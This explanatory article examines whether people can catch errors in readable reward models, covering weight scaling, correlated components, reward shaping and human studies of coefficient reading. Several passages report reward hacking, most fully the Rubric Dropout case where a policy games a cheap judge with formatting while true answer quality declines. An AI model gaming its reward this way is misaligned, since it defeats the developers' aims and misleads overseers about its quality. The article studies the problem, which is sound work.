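# Can human reviewers catch errors in the weights of readable reward models?

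## Readable reward models and what it means to catch an error in one

A reward function is a rule that gives a number to a state, an action or a response. Training changes an AI system so that its behaviour gets higher numbers. Engineers who train robots often write the rule by hand. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for chatbots, so developers fit one to judgements by people or another AI system about which of two responses is better. A reward function learned from such data is called a reward model.

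Most reward models for language models are neural: a network takes in a response and outputs a score, with no named parts for a person to inspect. A structured reward model instead computes its score from named components, such as accuracy or length, each multiplied by a weight that anyone can read. Researchers often call such models auditable, reasoning that people can check what they can read. Experiments can test the separate question of whether people who read the weights notice when the reward is wrong.

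### How errors in a reward reach the trained system

The behaviour rule that training produces is the policy: for each state, it gives the probability of each possible action. One recorded run of the policy is a trajectory, and the sum of the rewards along it is the return,

G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T,

often with later rewards counted for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return. It has no other access to what the designers had in mind, so a perfect training method is only as good as the measure it maximises, as Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, a review of reward functions for self-driving cars.

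For a learned reward, the usual starting point is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. A person sees a prompt x and two responses, y₁ and y₂, and picks one. The Bradley-Terry model turns the difference between two scores into the probability of that choice:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73% and a two-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts r to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The probabilities depend only on the differences between scores, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard design, in which the scorer is a language model with one extra layer that outputs a single number at the end of the response.

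Training passes a mistake in r directly to the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes an example. A code change flipped the signs of both the reward and a penalty that normally keeps the model's text close to ordinary language. With both signs flipped, the text stayed fluent while training pushed its content in exactly the wrong direction, producing "maximally bad output".

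Most errors are smaller and take longer to show. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions, using a cheap language model as the judge that supplied the reward. Every 20 steps, both this judge and a stronger one not used in training graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose until around step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The stronger judge also has faults, but a constant bias in either judge could not make one score fall while the other rose. The trained model had found ways to earn reward without writing better answers, which researchers call reward hacking.

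### Rewards built from named parts

The structured alternative is, in its simplest form, a weighted sum:

r(x) = w₁·f₁(x) + w₂·f₂(x) + … + wₙ·fₙ(x).

Here x is the behaviour to score, each f is a component and each w is that component's weight. The main kinds of structured reward model differ in where their components and weights come from.

**Hand-written sums.** In robotics and games, engineers choose both the terms and their weights. *HLO-AMP* (2026), a system for robots that walk and handle objects, lists eleven terms, with weights ranging in size from +10 for progress on the task, through −0.5 for a slipping foot, to −0.0005 on squared joint torque. Engineers tend to set such weights by trial and error. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had written a linear reward function and then adjusted it by hand until the learned driving satisfied them.

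In a **concept bottleneck model**, a neural network first predicts concepts that people have names for, and the model computes its score from those concepts alone. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) uses ten concepts, including helpfulness, verbosity and safety, with weights that depend on the prompt. *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs* (Go, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2023) takes a similar approach. It uses a language model to score each response on thirteen named features, adds the response's length, and fits fourteen fixed weights to preference data using the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum in place of r.

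*Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes a network with nineteen named output heads, each trained to predict a rating such as correctness or verbosity. A second, small network takes the prompt as input and sets the weight of each rating, so that safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. This means a reader has a new list of weights to examine for every prompt.

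**Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) compute the reward as a weighted sum of these features. GPT-4o labels the features afterwards by reading passages that activate each one and writing a description. For example, it described a feature with weight −0.000877 as "harmful actions and advice".

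**Rubrics.** A rubric is a checklist. A language model marks each item as met or unmet, and the reward is the weight of the items met divided by the total weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generates 7 to 20 items for each prompt and weights them 1.0 if essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. A response that meets one essential and one important item but misses one optional item scores 1.7 / 2.0, or 0.85. However, the paper's best results came from a variant in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall score, so the reward is no longer a readable sum of weights.

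### The claim that these models are auditable

Wang and colleagues give a simple argument for readability. If 40% of a response's score comes from its helpfulness and 60% from its length, a person who sees that split can tell that the model may favour long answers, and can remove length from the score.

Later papers often assert the benefit in passing. *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents its rubrics as a "transparent, auditable alternative to black-box neural reward models", but its supporting evidence is about accuracy and data efficiency. With a rubric derived from only 70 preference pairs, a small language model chose the better response 80.91% of the time on a standard benchmark, against 78.20% for a fully trained neural reward model. The judge reads the rubric as a whole and picks a winner, so a reviewer would have criteria to read but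 no weights. Yang and colleagues write that rubrics "make quality explicit and auditable" and cite the strong training gains that others have reported. In their own experiment, a policy learned to exploit a rubric whose every item was in plain English.

Laguna and colleagues address the question more directly by measuring whether their model predicts each named concept correctly, but GPT-4o supplied the correct answers and no human read the result. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the weight of one safety feature by a constant and saw the scores of safe responses to safety prompts rise while other scores barely moved. This is good evidence that adjusting a weight can control how the model scores responses. But the researchers already knew which weight they wanted to change, unlike a reviewer looking for an unknown fault.

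None of these results measures what readers can do, but the claim of auditability is about readers. It conflates three abilities: reading a weight, predicting its effect, and noticing that it is wrong. Anyone can read the −0.5 on foot slip in the robot's table. Predicting whether that weight will make the robot step cleanly, shuffle or refuse to move requires knowing the other ten terms and how training exploits them. Noticing that the weight is wrong means judging that it should have been, say, −5. A person can have either of the last two abilities without the other. A positive weight on flattery looks wrong even to someone with no idea how training works, while a specialist might predict a robot's gait correctly and never ask whether its owner wanted that gait.

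### Five kinds of error

Misspecification is a mismatch between what a reward function rewards and what its makers or users want. The form it takes affects how much of it a reviewer could find in a list of weights.

A weight has the **wrong sign** when it rewards what it should penalise, or the reverse. This is the easiest error to see in a list of weights. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) reports one in a rubric-based model built from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, where a fitted weight rewarded sycophancy. But the reader still has to know how each component is worded. Gunjal and colleagues give "pitfall" items a weight of +0.9, which looks like an error but isn't, because they phrase each pitfall as something the response avoids.

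A weight can have the right direction but the **wrong size**. A list of weights exposes this error only in part, because a weight's effect also depends on the scale of the component it multiplies. In the *HLO-AMP* table, the weight on joint torque is a thousand times smaller than the weight on foot slip. But the torque term is squared, so a single joint exerting 100 newton-metres would incur a penalty of 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5, which cancels the whole +5 bonus the robot earns at each step for staying upright. Go and colleagues rescale every component to the same average and spread before they fit the weights, which makes the weights comparable with one another but does not show how large they should be.

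A **missing component** is something that matters but that the reward function leaves out. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward that counts progress towards the destination but not the passengers' experience, so the car loses no reward for harsh acceleration. The omission is visible in the list of terms, but reviewers can notice it only if they have their own account of what belongs there.

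**A component may not measure what its name says.** Yang and colleagues describe how a policy can satisfy the item "well-organized" on every question by opening each answer with a tidy bulleted summary, whatever the content. Late in their medical run, the cheap judge marked about 40% of all the criteria as met when the stronger judge marked them as unmet. Wang and colleagues found that most of their named outputs rose and fell with verbosity, so a high score for some other quality was partly a score for length. They subtracted a share of the verbosity score from each output to remove the link. Reviewers can't see these problems in a weight, so they have to test the component itself on examples.

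**Weights that each look sensible can produce bad behaviour together.** A driving reward might give +1 for each metre of progress, −100 for a crash and nothing for staying parked. On a one-kilometre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns 500 − 100 = 400, while a car that stays parked earns 0. Knox and colleagues made this comparison for nine published driving rewards and found that seven gave the crash the higher score. Even the strictest of the nine would have rated a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Overlap between components causes similar trouble. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the car counts twice. The list of weights may contain everything needed to find such errors, but a reviewer has to think of the right trajectory and add up its reward.

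### How to tell whether a reviewer has caught an error

To measure how well reviewers detect errors, researchers can plant errors in some reward functions and leave others sound. Reviewers then flag the ones they believe are faulty. A hit is a flag on a faulty reward function, and a false alarm is a flag on a sound one.

Judging a reviewer's skill requires both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Suppose a reviewer sees ten faulty reward functions and ten sound ones, and flags eight of the faulty ones and six of the sound ones. The hit rate is 80%, but the false-alarm rate is 60%, so the reviewer flags most functions of either kind. Twelve of the twenty verdicts are right (eight hits and four sound functions passed), while coin flips would average ten. Someone who flagged fourteen of the twenty at random would expect seven hits and would get eight or more about 31% of the time, so the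 reviewer has shown little skill. A study that included only faulty reward functions would have found the 80% hit rate but had no false-alarm rate to compare it with.

Chance level is the score a reviewer would get by guessing, and it depends on the task. It is 50% when half the reward functions are faulty and the reviewer must flag or pass each one, or when the reviewer must pick the sounder of two. It is 9% when the reviewer must find the one wrong weight among the eleven in the robot's table. A score of 40% would therefore be worse than guessing in the first two tasks but much better than guessing in the third.

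How often a reviewer's flags are correct also depends on the share of cases that are faulty. Studies often plant errors in half of their material, but real faults may be rarer. If one reward function in ten were faulty, the reviewer above would flag 62 of every 100, and only 8 of those 62 would be faulty.

Finally, a reviewer who flags a model because of a harmless term and overlooks the planted error still scores a hit, unless the study also requires reviewers to say what is wrong.

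## How a plausible list of weights can hide a wrong reward

A list of weights doesn't show how much each component varies or which components vary together, and the effect of each weight depends on both. Two very different sets of weights can also reward the same behaviour. A reviewer can therefore read every weight correctly and still approve a faulty reward function, or flag a sound one.

### The spread behind each weight

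Suppose the reward for a chatbot's answer is

r = 2 × accuracy + 0.01 × length,

where accuracy runs from 0 to 1 and length is a number of words. Accuracy seems to count 200 times as much as length. To compare the two fairly, write each component as f = μ + σz. Here μ is the component's average, σ is its standard deviation (a measure of how widely its values spread), and z is the number of standard deviations by which an answer lies above the average. The reward becomes

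r = (w₁μ₁ + w₂μ₂) + w₁σ₁·z₁ + w₂σ₂·z₂.

The part in brackets is the same for every answer, so comparisons between answers depend on the standardised weights, wσ. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.2 and length one of 150 words, the standardised weights are 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 for accuracy and 0.01 × 150 = 1.5 for length. An answer one standard deviation above average in length therefore gains almost four times as much as an answer one standard deviation above average in accuracy. If the two components are uncorrelated, length accounts for 1.5² / (0.4² + 1.5²), or 93%, of the variance in the reward. *CorrGRPO* (2026), a paper on training with several rewards at once, reports a similar case, in which a single reward's variance made up about 91% of the variance of the total.

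The training method can change what the weights mean. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common method for language models, samples several responses to each prompt, adds up each response's rewards and compares the total with the group's average. *GDPO* (2026) introduces a variant that divides each reward by its own standard deviation within the group before adding. The listed weights are then already standardised, so weights of 2 and 0.01 make accuracy 200 times as important as length. The same weights produce opposite priorities under the two methods, and the list doesn't show which method the developers used.

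Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, derive that the rescaling turns a weight w into a weight of w/σ on the original reward, where σ is that reward's standard deviation. Because the variant calculates σ separately for each prompt, the effective weight differs between prompts. If accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.05 among the answers to one question and 0.25 among the answers to another, each point of accuracy is worth five times as much on the first question. The standard deviation also changes as the policy learns, so standardised weights that a reviewer checks before training may be out of date by the end.

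### Components that rise and fall together

Standardising is not enough when components are correlated. Suppose accuracy, A, and length, L, both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, because fuller answers tend to be more accurate. Users care only about accuracy, so the true weights are (1, 0). A model fitted to preference data has the weights (0.6, 0.45):

true reward: r* = A

fitted reward: r̂ = 0.6A + 0.45L

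The correlation between the two rewards is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. The steps are:

Cov(r̂, r*) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.005

Var(r̂) = 0.6² + 0.45² + 2 × 0.6 × 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.0485

Corr(r̂, r*) = 1.005 / (√1.0485 × √1) ≈ 0.98.

If the scores are normally distributed, the two rewards prefer the same answer in about 94% of random pairs. They agree so often because an answer one standard deviation more accurate is also, on average, 0.9 standard deviations longer. Its fitted reward is therefore higher by an average of 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.005, very close to the correct value of 1.

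The fitted and true rewards stop agreeing when only length changes. Each standard deviation of padding adds 0.45 to the fitted reward and nothing to the true one. A policy that makes its answers two standard deviations longer and one standard deviation less accurate gains 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 in fitted reward while losing 1 in true reward. Such answers were rare in the preference data, but training a policy on the fitted reward can make them common.

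The data also provide little information about how to divide the weight between the two features. A reward with weights of (0.5, 0.5) would have a correlation of 0.97 with the true reward, and so would one with weights of (1.5, −0.55). Small sampling differences could therefore determine whether the fitted model rewards or penalises length.

Olaleye and colleagues point out that a weight can have three different meanings when components overlap. Applying their formulas to the fitted weights above gives these values:

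| Meaning of the weight | Accuracy | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Change in reward when this component alone rises by one standard deviation | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Weight on the closest uncorrelated version of the component | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Covariance of the component with the total reward | 1.005 | 0.99 |

The top row shows the incentive to pad answers. The bottom row covers a sample of ordinary answers, in which a reviewer would see reward rise almost as steeply with length as with accuracy. That pattern would not prove the weights wrong, because the covariance between length and reward would be 0.9 even under the true weights.

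Olaleye and colleagues measured the overlap between rewards while training a small language model to call software tools. Their rewards for format, length and structure dropped to zero whenever an answer earned no credit for accuracy, so the rewards tended to rise and fall together. In a sum of standardised rewards, the overlap accounted for 34% of the variance with two rewards, 49% with three and 57% with four.

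Removing the correlation between rewards before applying the weights can reverse a weight's effect. With two rewards of listed weights a > b > 0, the smaller weight's effective value turns negative when the correlation exceeds 2ab / (a² + b²). In one experiment on a mathematics task, the listed weights were 1 for a correct answer and 0.3 for correct formatting, which puts the threshold at 0.55. The correlation was about 0.98, so the effective weights became +2.94 and −2.01. The formatting score fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training, although anyone reading the list would have seen a modest bonus for good formatting.

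Statisticians have found the same problem in rankings of countries and universities. In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) examined six such indices, including the Human Development Index. They compared each variable's declared importance with a measure of how strongly the final index depends on it, and in many cases the two were very different. Often, because of correlations in the data, no positive weights could produce the declared importance. Equal weights don't solve the problem. *Purely analytic composites* (2026) shows that even if every variable has the same spread and weight, those most correlated with the rest contribute more to the variance of the total.

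Such checks take more work when the list is long. The model that Gaebler and colleagues built from Anthropic's constitution uses 89 weighted items, which form 3,916 pairs that might overlap.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

The accuracy example is invented, but models fitted to real data show the same ambiguity. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, Chang, Tan and colleagues (2021) compared generalised additive models, which predict an outcome by adding up one curve for each input. A weighted sum is the special case where every curve is a straight line. People can read the curves much as they would read a list of weights.

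One of the datasets Chang and colleagues used covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, and whether they reoffended. Three models predicted reoffending about equally well, but their curves differed. One model's curves suggested that the data contained no racial bias, while another's indicated a strong bias. Length of stay had no effect in one model, but in another, risk rose steeply with it. The model with no apparent racial bias was slightly more accurate than the one with a strong bias, but the researchers warn against believing it for that reason.

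Part of the disagreement comes from how the models choose their inputs. A method that favours a few strong inputs can leave race out and assign its effect to a correlated input, such as postcode. Chang and colleagues compared two versions of an algorithm, one that spreads credit over many inputs and another that concentrates it on a few. On the Florida data, the two versions' overall prediction error differed by only 0.5%, but the concentrated version showed almost no effect of race. Its error was 6% higher for Asian defendants, though the data included only 31 of them.

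These models predict outcomes and are not used to train anything. But fitting a structured reward model to preferences is also a prediction problem, so the same ambiguity can arise. For example, a zero weight on flattery would be weak evidence that a reward model does not reward flattery, because the model might reward it under "friendly tone" instead.

### Different numbers with the same ranking

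So far the danger has been a wrong reward that looks right. In tasks with many steps, a sound reward can also look wrong. Engineers often add small rewards for progress to make learning faster, and one way of adding them leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged. It uses a potential, Φ, which assigns a number to each state. For a move from state s to state s′ by action a, the new reward is

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

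Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps into the future counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the extra terms add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The +γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, the +γ²Φ(s₂) from the second cancels the −γ²Φ(s₂) from the third, and so on. After T steps, only −Φ(s₀) and γᵀΦ(s_T) remain. The method requires Φ to be zero in any state that ends the task, and in an endless task γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so the last term vanishes in both cases. This leaves

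G′ = G − Φ(s₀).

Every behaviour that begins in the same state loses the same amount, so the ranking stays as it was.

Consider a robot in a corridor with three positions: start, middle and goal. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, with γ = 0.9. Let Φ be 5 at the start, 20 in the middle and 0 at the goal.

| Step | Original reward | Reward with potential added |
|---|---|---|
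| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 5 = 13 |
| Middle to goal | 10 | 10 + 0 − 20 = −10 |
| Wait at the start | 0 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 |
| Wait in the middle | 0 | 0.9 × 20 − 20 = −2 |

A reviewer looking at the right-hand column would see a penalty of 10 for reaching the goal and probably report a sign error. But walking to the goal still returns more than waiting. It returns 13 − 0.9 × 10 = 4, while waiting forever, either at the start or after walking to the middle, returns −5. The original returns were 9, 0 and 0, so each has fallen by 5, the potential at the start.

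Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, prove that, in tasks without a time limit, the guarantee holds for every potential only when the behaviours share the same distribution of start states. In the corridor, a run from the middle to the goal originally returns 10, and a run from the start returns 9. Adding the potential changes these returns to −10 and 4, which reverses their order. Training must also use the same discount factor that was used to add the potential. If an engineer keeps the right-hand column but trains with γ = 0.5, reaching the goal returns 13 − 5 = 8, while stopping in the middle returns 13 − 2 = 11, so the robot would learn to stop one step short of the goal.

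Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically in a given environment exactly when they differ only by a potential of this kind, by multiplication by a positive number, or by moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, earning 1 in both is equivalent to earning 2 in one and 0 in the other.

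The numerical distance between two lists of weights is a poor guide to how differently they rank behaviour. The weights (0.01, −0.01) and (−0.01, 0.01) are close together but rank behaviours in opposite orders. Multiplying (1, −1) by 100 gives (100, −100), which is far from the original but ranks behaviours the same way, as long as training adds no other term whose size stays fixed.

### What unlimited data could settle

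Collecting more preferences would remove some of this ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues work out how much would remain with infinite data. A reward function is partially identifiable when the data can narrow down the candidates but never to just one.

Suppose people compare complete trajectories, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with returns in place of scores. Even infinitely many comparisons could not determine any potential that has the same value in every start state, or the reward for moves that the system can never reach. If a reviewer found a strange number attached to an unreachable move, no comparison could have corrected it.

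If people can also compare fragments of trajectories, down to single steps, the ambiguity from potentials disappears. Human mistakes also help, because they make it possible to recover the scale of the reward. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people make mistakes less often as the gap in return grows, so the size of the gap can be inferred from how often they make them. If people never made mistakes, their choices would show only which trajectory was better. All this assumes that people choose as the formula describes, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions are unlikely to hold perfectly.

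Ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred from watching someone act is not guaranteed to favour the right behaviour in a new environment if actions have different effects there in even one state.

A short list of named components allows less of this freedom than the theorems do, because it can include a potential only if the components can express it. Terms for distance or progress often can. A chatbot that receives one score per answer has a simpler version of this freedom. Adding a number that depends only on the prompt doesn't change how answers to that prompt rank, so a large weight on "the question is about medicine" would not affect which answer wins.

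### Simplifying a reward before showing it

If many reward functions are equivalent, a reviewer could look at the simplest of them. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, propose finding it automatically. Their method searches for the potential that minimises a proxy for how hard the reward is to read. One proxy is the average size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth functions. The method only needs to query the reward function, so it works on neural reward models too. In the corridor, subtracting the potential would turn the 13 and −10 back into 0 and 10.

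Jenner and Gleave tested the method on a ten-by-ten grid with a reward of 1 at one goal square. They disguised this reward with several potentials, including a random one, and the method recovered something close to the original each time. It did less well on learned rewards. Models trained on simulated preferences still looked noisy after simplification, and those trained on demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. In a task where a car must climb a hill, the method simplified the learned rewards but left some noise. It had removed potentials cleanly from the true reward in the same task, so the remaining noise was probably real error in the learned models.

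Jenner and Gleave judged readability by the two cost functions and by looking at the plots. They did not ask other people to read the plots or find a fault in them, so the experiments show that the method can simplify a disguised reward, but not whether this helps reviewers catch more errors. Equivalent rewards can also be easier or harder to learn from, so in practice, training on the original and the simplified version might produce different policies.

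### Odd weights that change little

Weights can also be far from ideal without doing any damage. Selder, Kristensson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning for Upper Extremity Interaction*, trained more than 500 policies to move a simulated human arm with 26 muscles. Their reward had three terms:

r = w_bonus × (task done) − w_distance × (distance to target) − w_effort × (effort).

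In one task, the arm had four seconds to press whichever of four buttons matched a colour on a display. Without the effort term, every bonus weight tested from 0.5 to 100 led to a 100% success rate. Larger bonuses slowed learning, which took 12 million steps with a weight of 8 and 24 million with a weight of 100. Distance weights between 0.1 and 10 also made little difference to success, although with low weights the arm sometimes hit a button with the back of the hand and needed several attempts.

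Other changes broke the behaviour. At a bonus weight of 0.25, half the lowest value that worked, the arm usually approached the buttons but didn't press them. With three of the four effort formulas Selder and colleagues tested, weights above 10 either stopped the arm from completing the task or let it press only the nearest button. In a second task, where the arm could collect the bonus repeatedly by following a moving target, a bonus weight of 8 gave worse results than no bonus.

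This is probably because the bonus and the distance term both favour reaching the button, so their exact ratio matters little once the bonus is large enough to make pressing worthwhile. The effort term instead favours staying still, which saves the most effort. The size of a weight therefore matters most where components conflict.

This affects how researchers should plant errors. Suppose they raised the bonus from 8 to 100 in the button task, with no effort term, and counted the change as a fault. They would mark reviewers wrong for passing a reward function that still trained the arm to press the right button every time.

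## Whether seeing a model's coefficients helps people notice its mistakes

Researchers have studied how people use readable models that predict prices, incomes and medical risks. None of these studies involved a reward function, but the models have much the same form as structured reward models, with weights or curves that people can inspect. Predictions are in one way easier to check, because people can compare a predicted price with the price a buyer paid, whereas nobody can look up the true reward for a chatbot's answer.

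### Pricing apartments with a visible formula

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. The researchers preregistered their hypotheses before collecting data. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear regression, a weighted sum fitted to past sales.

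The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area, its numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms, and its distance from the subway. Four groups also had a model, which used either two of the facts (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, with its coefficients either visible or hidden. A fifth group had no model. All four versions of the model gave the same rounded prediction for every apartment but one, so differences between the four groups had to come from how the model was presented.

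Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each, and then worked through twelve new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then estimated the price themselves. If m is the prediction, g the guess and e the estimate, then |m − g| measures how badly someone simulates the model, and |m − e| measures how far they depart from it. A small departure was best on ordinary apartments, because the model was more accurate than the participants, but a large one was best where the model was badly wrong.

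People who could see the two-feature formula were the best at simulating the model (p < 0.001, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if presentation had no effect). But their estimates were about as far from the model's predictions as those of people who saw an eight-feature model with hidden coefficients (p = 0.5). On average, participants would have done better by copying the model's answer.

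The last two apartments tested whether people could correct the model. One was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. The researchers invented the other, which had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Both versions of the model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so they valued the invented apartment at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one bathroom.

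People who could see the $350,000 coefficient corrected the prediction for the three-bathroom apartment less than people who could not (p = 0.003). The apartment didn't exist, so there was no sale price to compare their estimates with, but people without a model priced it lower than people with one. On the real two-bathroom apartment, people with visible coefficients and people with hidden ones did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the prediction, but those with visible coefficients ended up further from the actual price (p < 0.001). People without a model came closest to the actual price.

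In a second experiment, 750 new participants saw the same apartments with prices divided by ten, which made the prices more like typical American ones. The results were nearly the same. In both experiments, people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at simulating the model, following it and estimating ordinary prices, although the researchers had not planned that comparison.

### Why visible coefficients did harm

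The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which 1,000 new participants estimated all twelve prices before they heard of any model. They then saw the model and could revise their estimates. On the two odd apartments, people with visible coefficients corrected the predictions about as well as people with hidden ones (p = 0.34 and p = 0.85). Estimating first may have made them look properly at each apartment. But the researchers did not randomly assign people to estimate first or later, and they also shortened the practice and stopped asking participants to guess the model's prediction.

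This experiment also measured how much people moved towards the model's answer. If e₁ is the estimate before seeing the prediction and e₂ the estimate afterwards, the weight of advice is

|e₂ − e₁| / |m − e₁|.

Participants gave about the same weight to predictions from the visible two-feature formula as to those from the hidden eight-feature one. The weight is the fraction of the way someone moves from their own estimate toward the model's, so a person who starts at $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.1 million has given it a weight of 0.25. Labelling the hidden model a "human expert" made no significant difference to the weight.

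In a pilot of this experiment, participants saw the model after each estimate and then moved on to the next apartment. Unexpectedly, those shown the two-feature formula gave first estimates that were unusually close to predictions they had not yet seen. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that these people had learned the formula's figures of $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot and were applying them unprompted. Similarly, a reviewer who reads a reward model's weights before deciding what good behaviour looks like could end up judging the weights by a standard taken from them.

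The researchers had two explanations for the harm. One was information overload, meaning that people busy with the coefficients might not notice that an apartment was odd. The other was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number already in mind. In the first two experiments, people made their final estimate with their own guess of the model's prediction on the screen. Those who could see the formula had guessed the model's prediction accurately, so their anchor was too high, while the others had apparently assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so their anchor was lower.

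The fourth experiment, with 800 new participants, removed the guessing step and used only the two-feature model. It included two invented apartments of 726 and 350 square feet, each with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Half of the participants saw a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, visible coefficients again led to smaller corrections on both apartments (p < 0.001), so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain the effect. The message made people depart further from the model's predictions. Among those who saw it, the gap between the visible-coefficient and hidden-coefficient groups disappeared for the larger apartment (p = 0.996) and was no longer significant for the smaller one (p = 0.10).

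The message's effect fits the overload explanation but does not establish it. The message would also have helped if people had seen the odd layout and trusted the prediction anyway because they could follow the arithmetic. If the amount of information were the cause, people should have corrected the model less well with eight coefficients than with two, but Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of features on how well people corrected it, so they dropped the eight-feature version from the last experiment.

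### Correcting a prediction and finding a bad coefficient

The participants were pricing apartments, and nobody asked them whether $350,000 was a sensible value for a bathroom. They had to notice that the apartment in front of them was strange to correct the prediction, but they would have had to imagine a strange apartment to find fault with the coefficient.

The researchers write that they could easily see from the formula that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and that finding such a case with a black-box model would have been harder. So the coefficient that helped them find a weakness was the same one that hindered people who were trying to price an apartment. This is a favourable example, though, because the researchers had built the model themselves and only needed to find one flaw of their own choosing.

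The coefficient on bathrooms helps predict prices but would be a bad incentive, like the weight on length in a chatbot's reward. The models explained 82% of the variation in prices, probably because apartments with more bathrooms tend to be better in other ways. If the formula were a reward for designing apartments, each extra bathroom would add as much reward as 350 square feet of floor space, and training would produce apartments with far too many bathrooms.

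A sound coefficient can also look wrong. The eight-feature model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which compensated for the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that some participants may have mistaken this weight for an error and so trusted the model less.

### Predicting what a coefficient will do

In the apartment model, one more bathroom always added the same amount to the output. Many models instead predict a probability by passing a weighted sum through an S-shaped curve, as the Bradley-Terry formula does. How much each weight changes that probability then depends on where on the curve a case starts.

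Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues (2024), in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?*, give the example of a model that predicts a bad outcome, such as a loan default, and has a coefficient of 1.61 on some feature. Raising the feature by one unit multiplies the odds by e^1.61, or about 5. For Alice, whose risk is 10%, the steps are:

odds before = 0.10 / 0.90 = 0.111

odds after = 5 × 0.111 = 0.556

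risk after = 0.556 / 1.556 = 36%.

Bob starts at 25%, and the same calculation raises his risk to 62.5%. If the lender treats anyone above 50% as high-risk, the change moves Bob into the high-risk group but not Alice. The weights of a reward model fitted with the Bradley-Terry formula work the same way. Adding 1.61 points to a response's score raises its chance of being preferred over another response from 50% to 83%, but only from 90% to 98% if it started at 90%.

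Dervovic and colleagues tested whether specialists could reason about such models. They invited 101 AI researchers and practitioners at the bank JPMorgan Chase and analysed answers from 36. Each participant saw the coefficients of a two-feature logistic model, along with an input and its output, and said whether changing one feature would raise or lower the output, and by roughly how much. Participants did the same for a simplified version that replaced the S-shaped curve with a straight line cut off at 0 and 1. There, the coefficient of 1.61 becomes 0.31, which adds 31 percentage points to anyone's risk until it reaches 100%.

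Participants could mostly tell the direction of the change, since the sign of the coefficient shows it. They did only slightly better with the linear model than with the logistic model (95% confidence interval for the difference: 3 to 16 percentage points). For the size of the change, the linear model's advantage was larger, with an interval of 23 to 50 points. "Don't know" was the most common answer for the logistic model, and few answers were correct.

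The researchers made the test harder by not telling participants what kind of model the coefficients belonged to, so people had to infer the formula from three practice examples. A reviewer who knew the formula and had a calculator could work out the answer. Still, the result suggests that AI specialists cannot reliably judge the size of an effect by looking at a weight, even when the model has only two.

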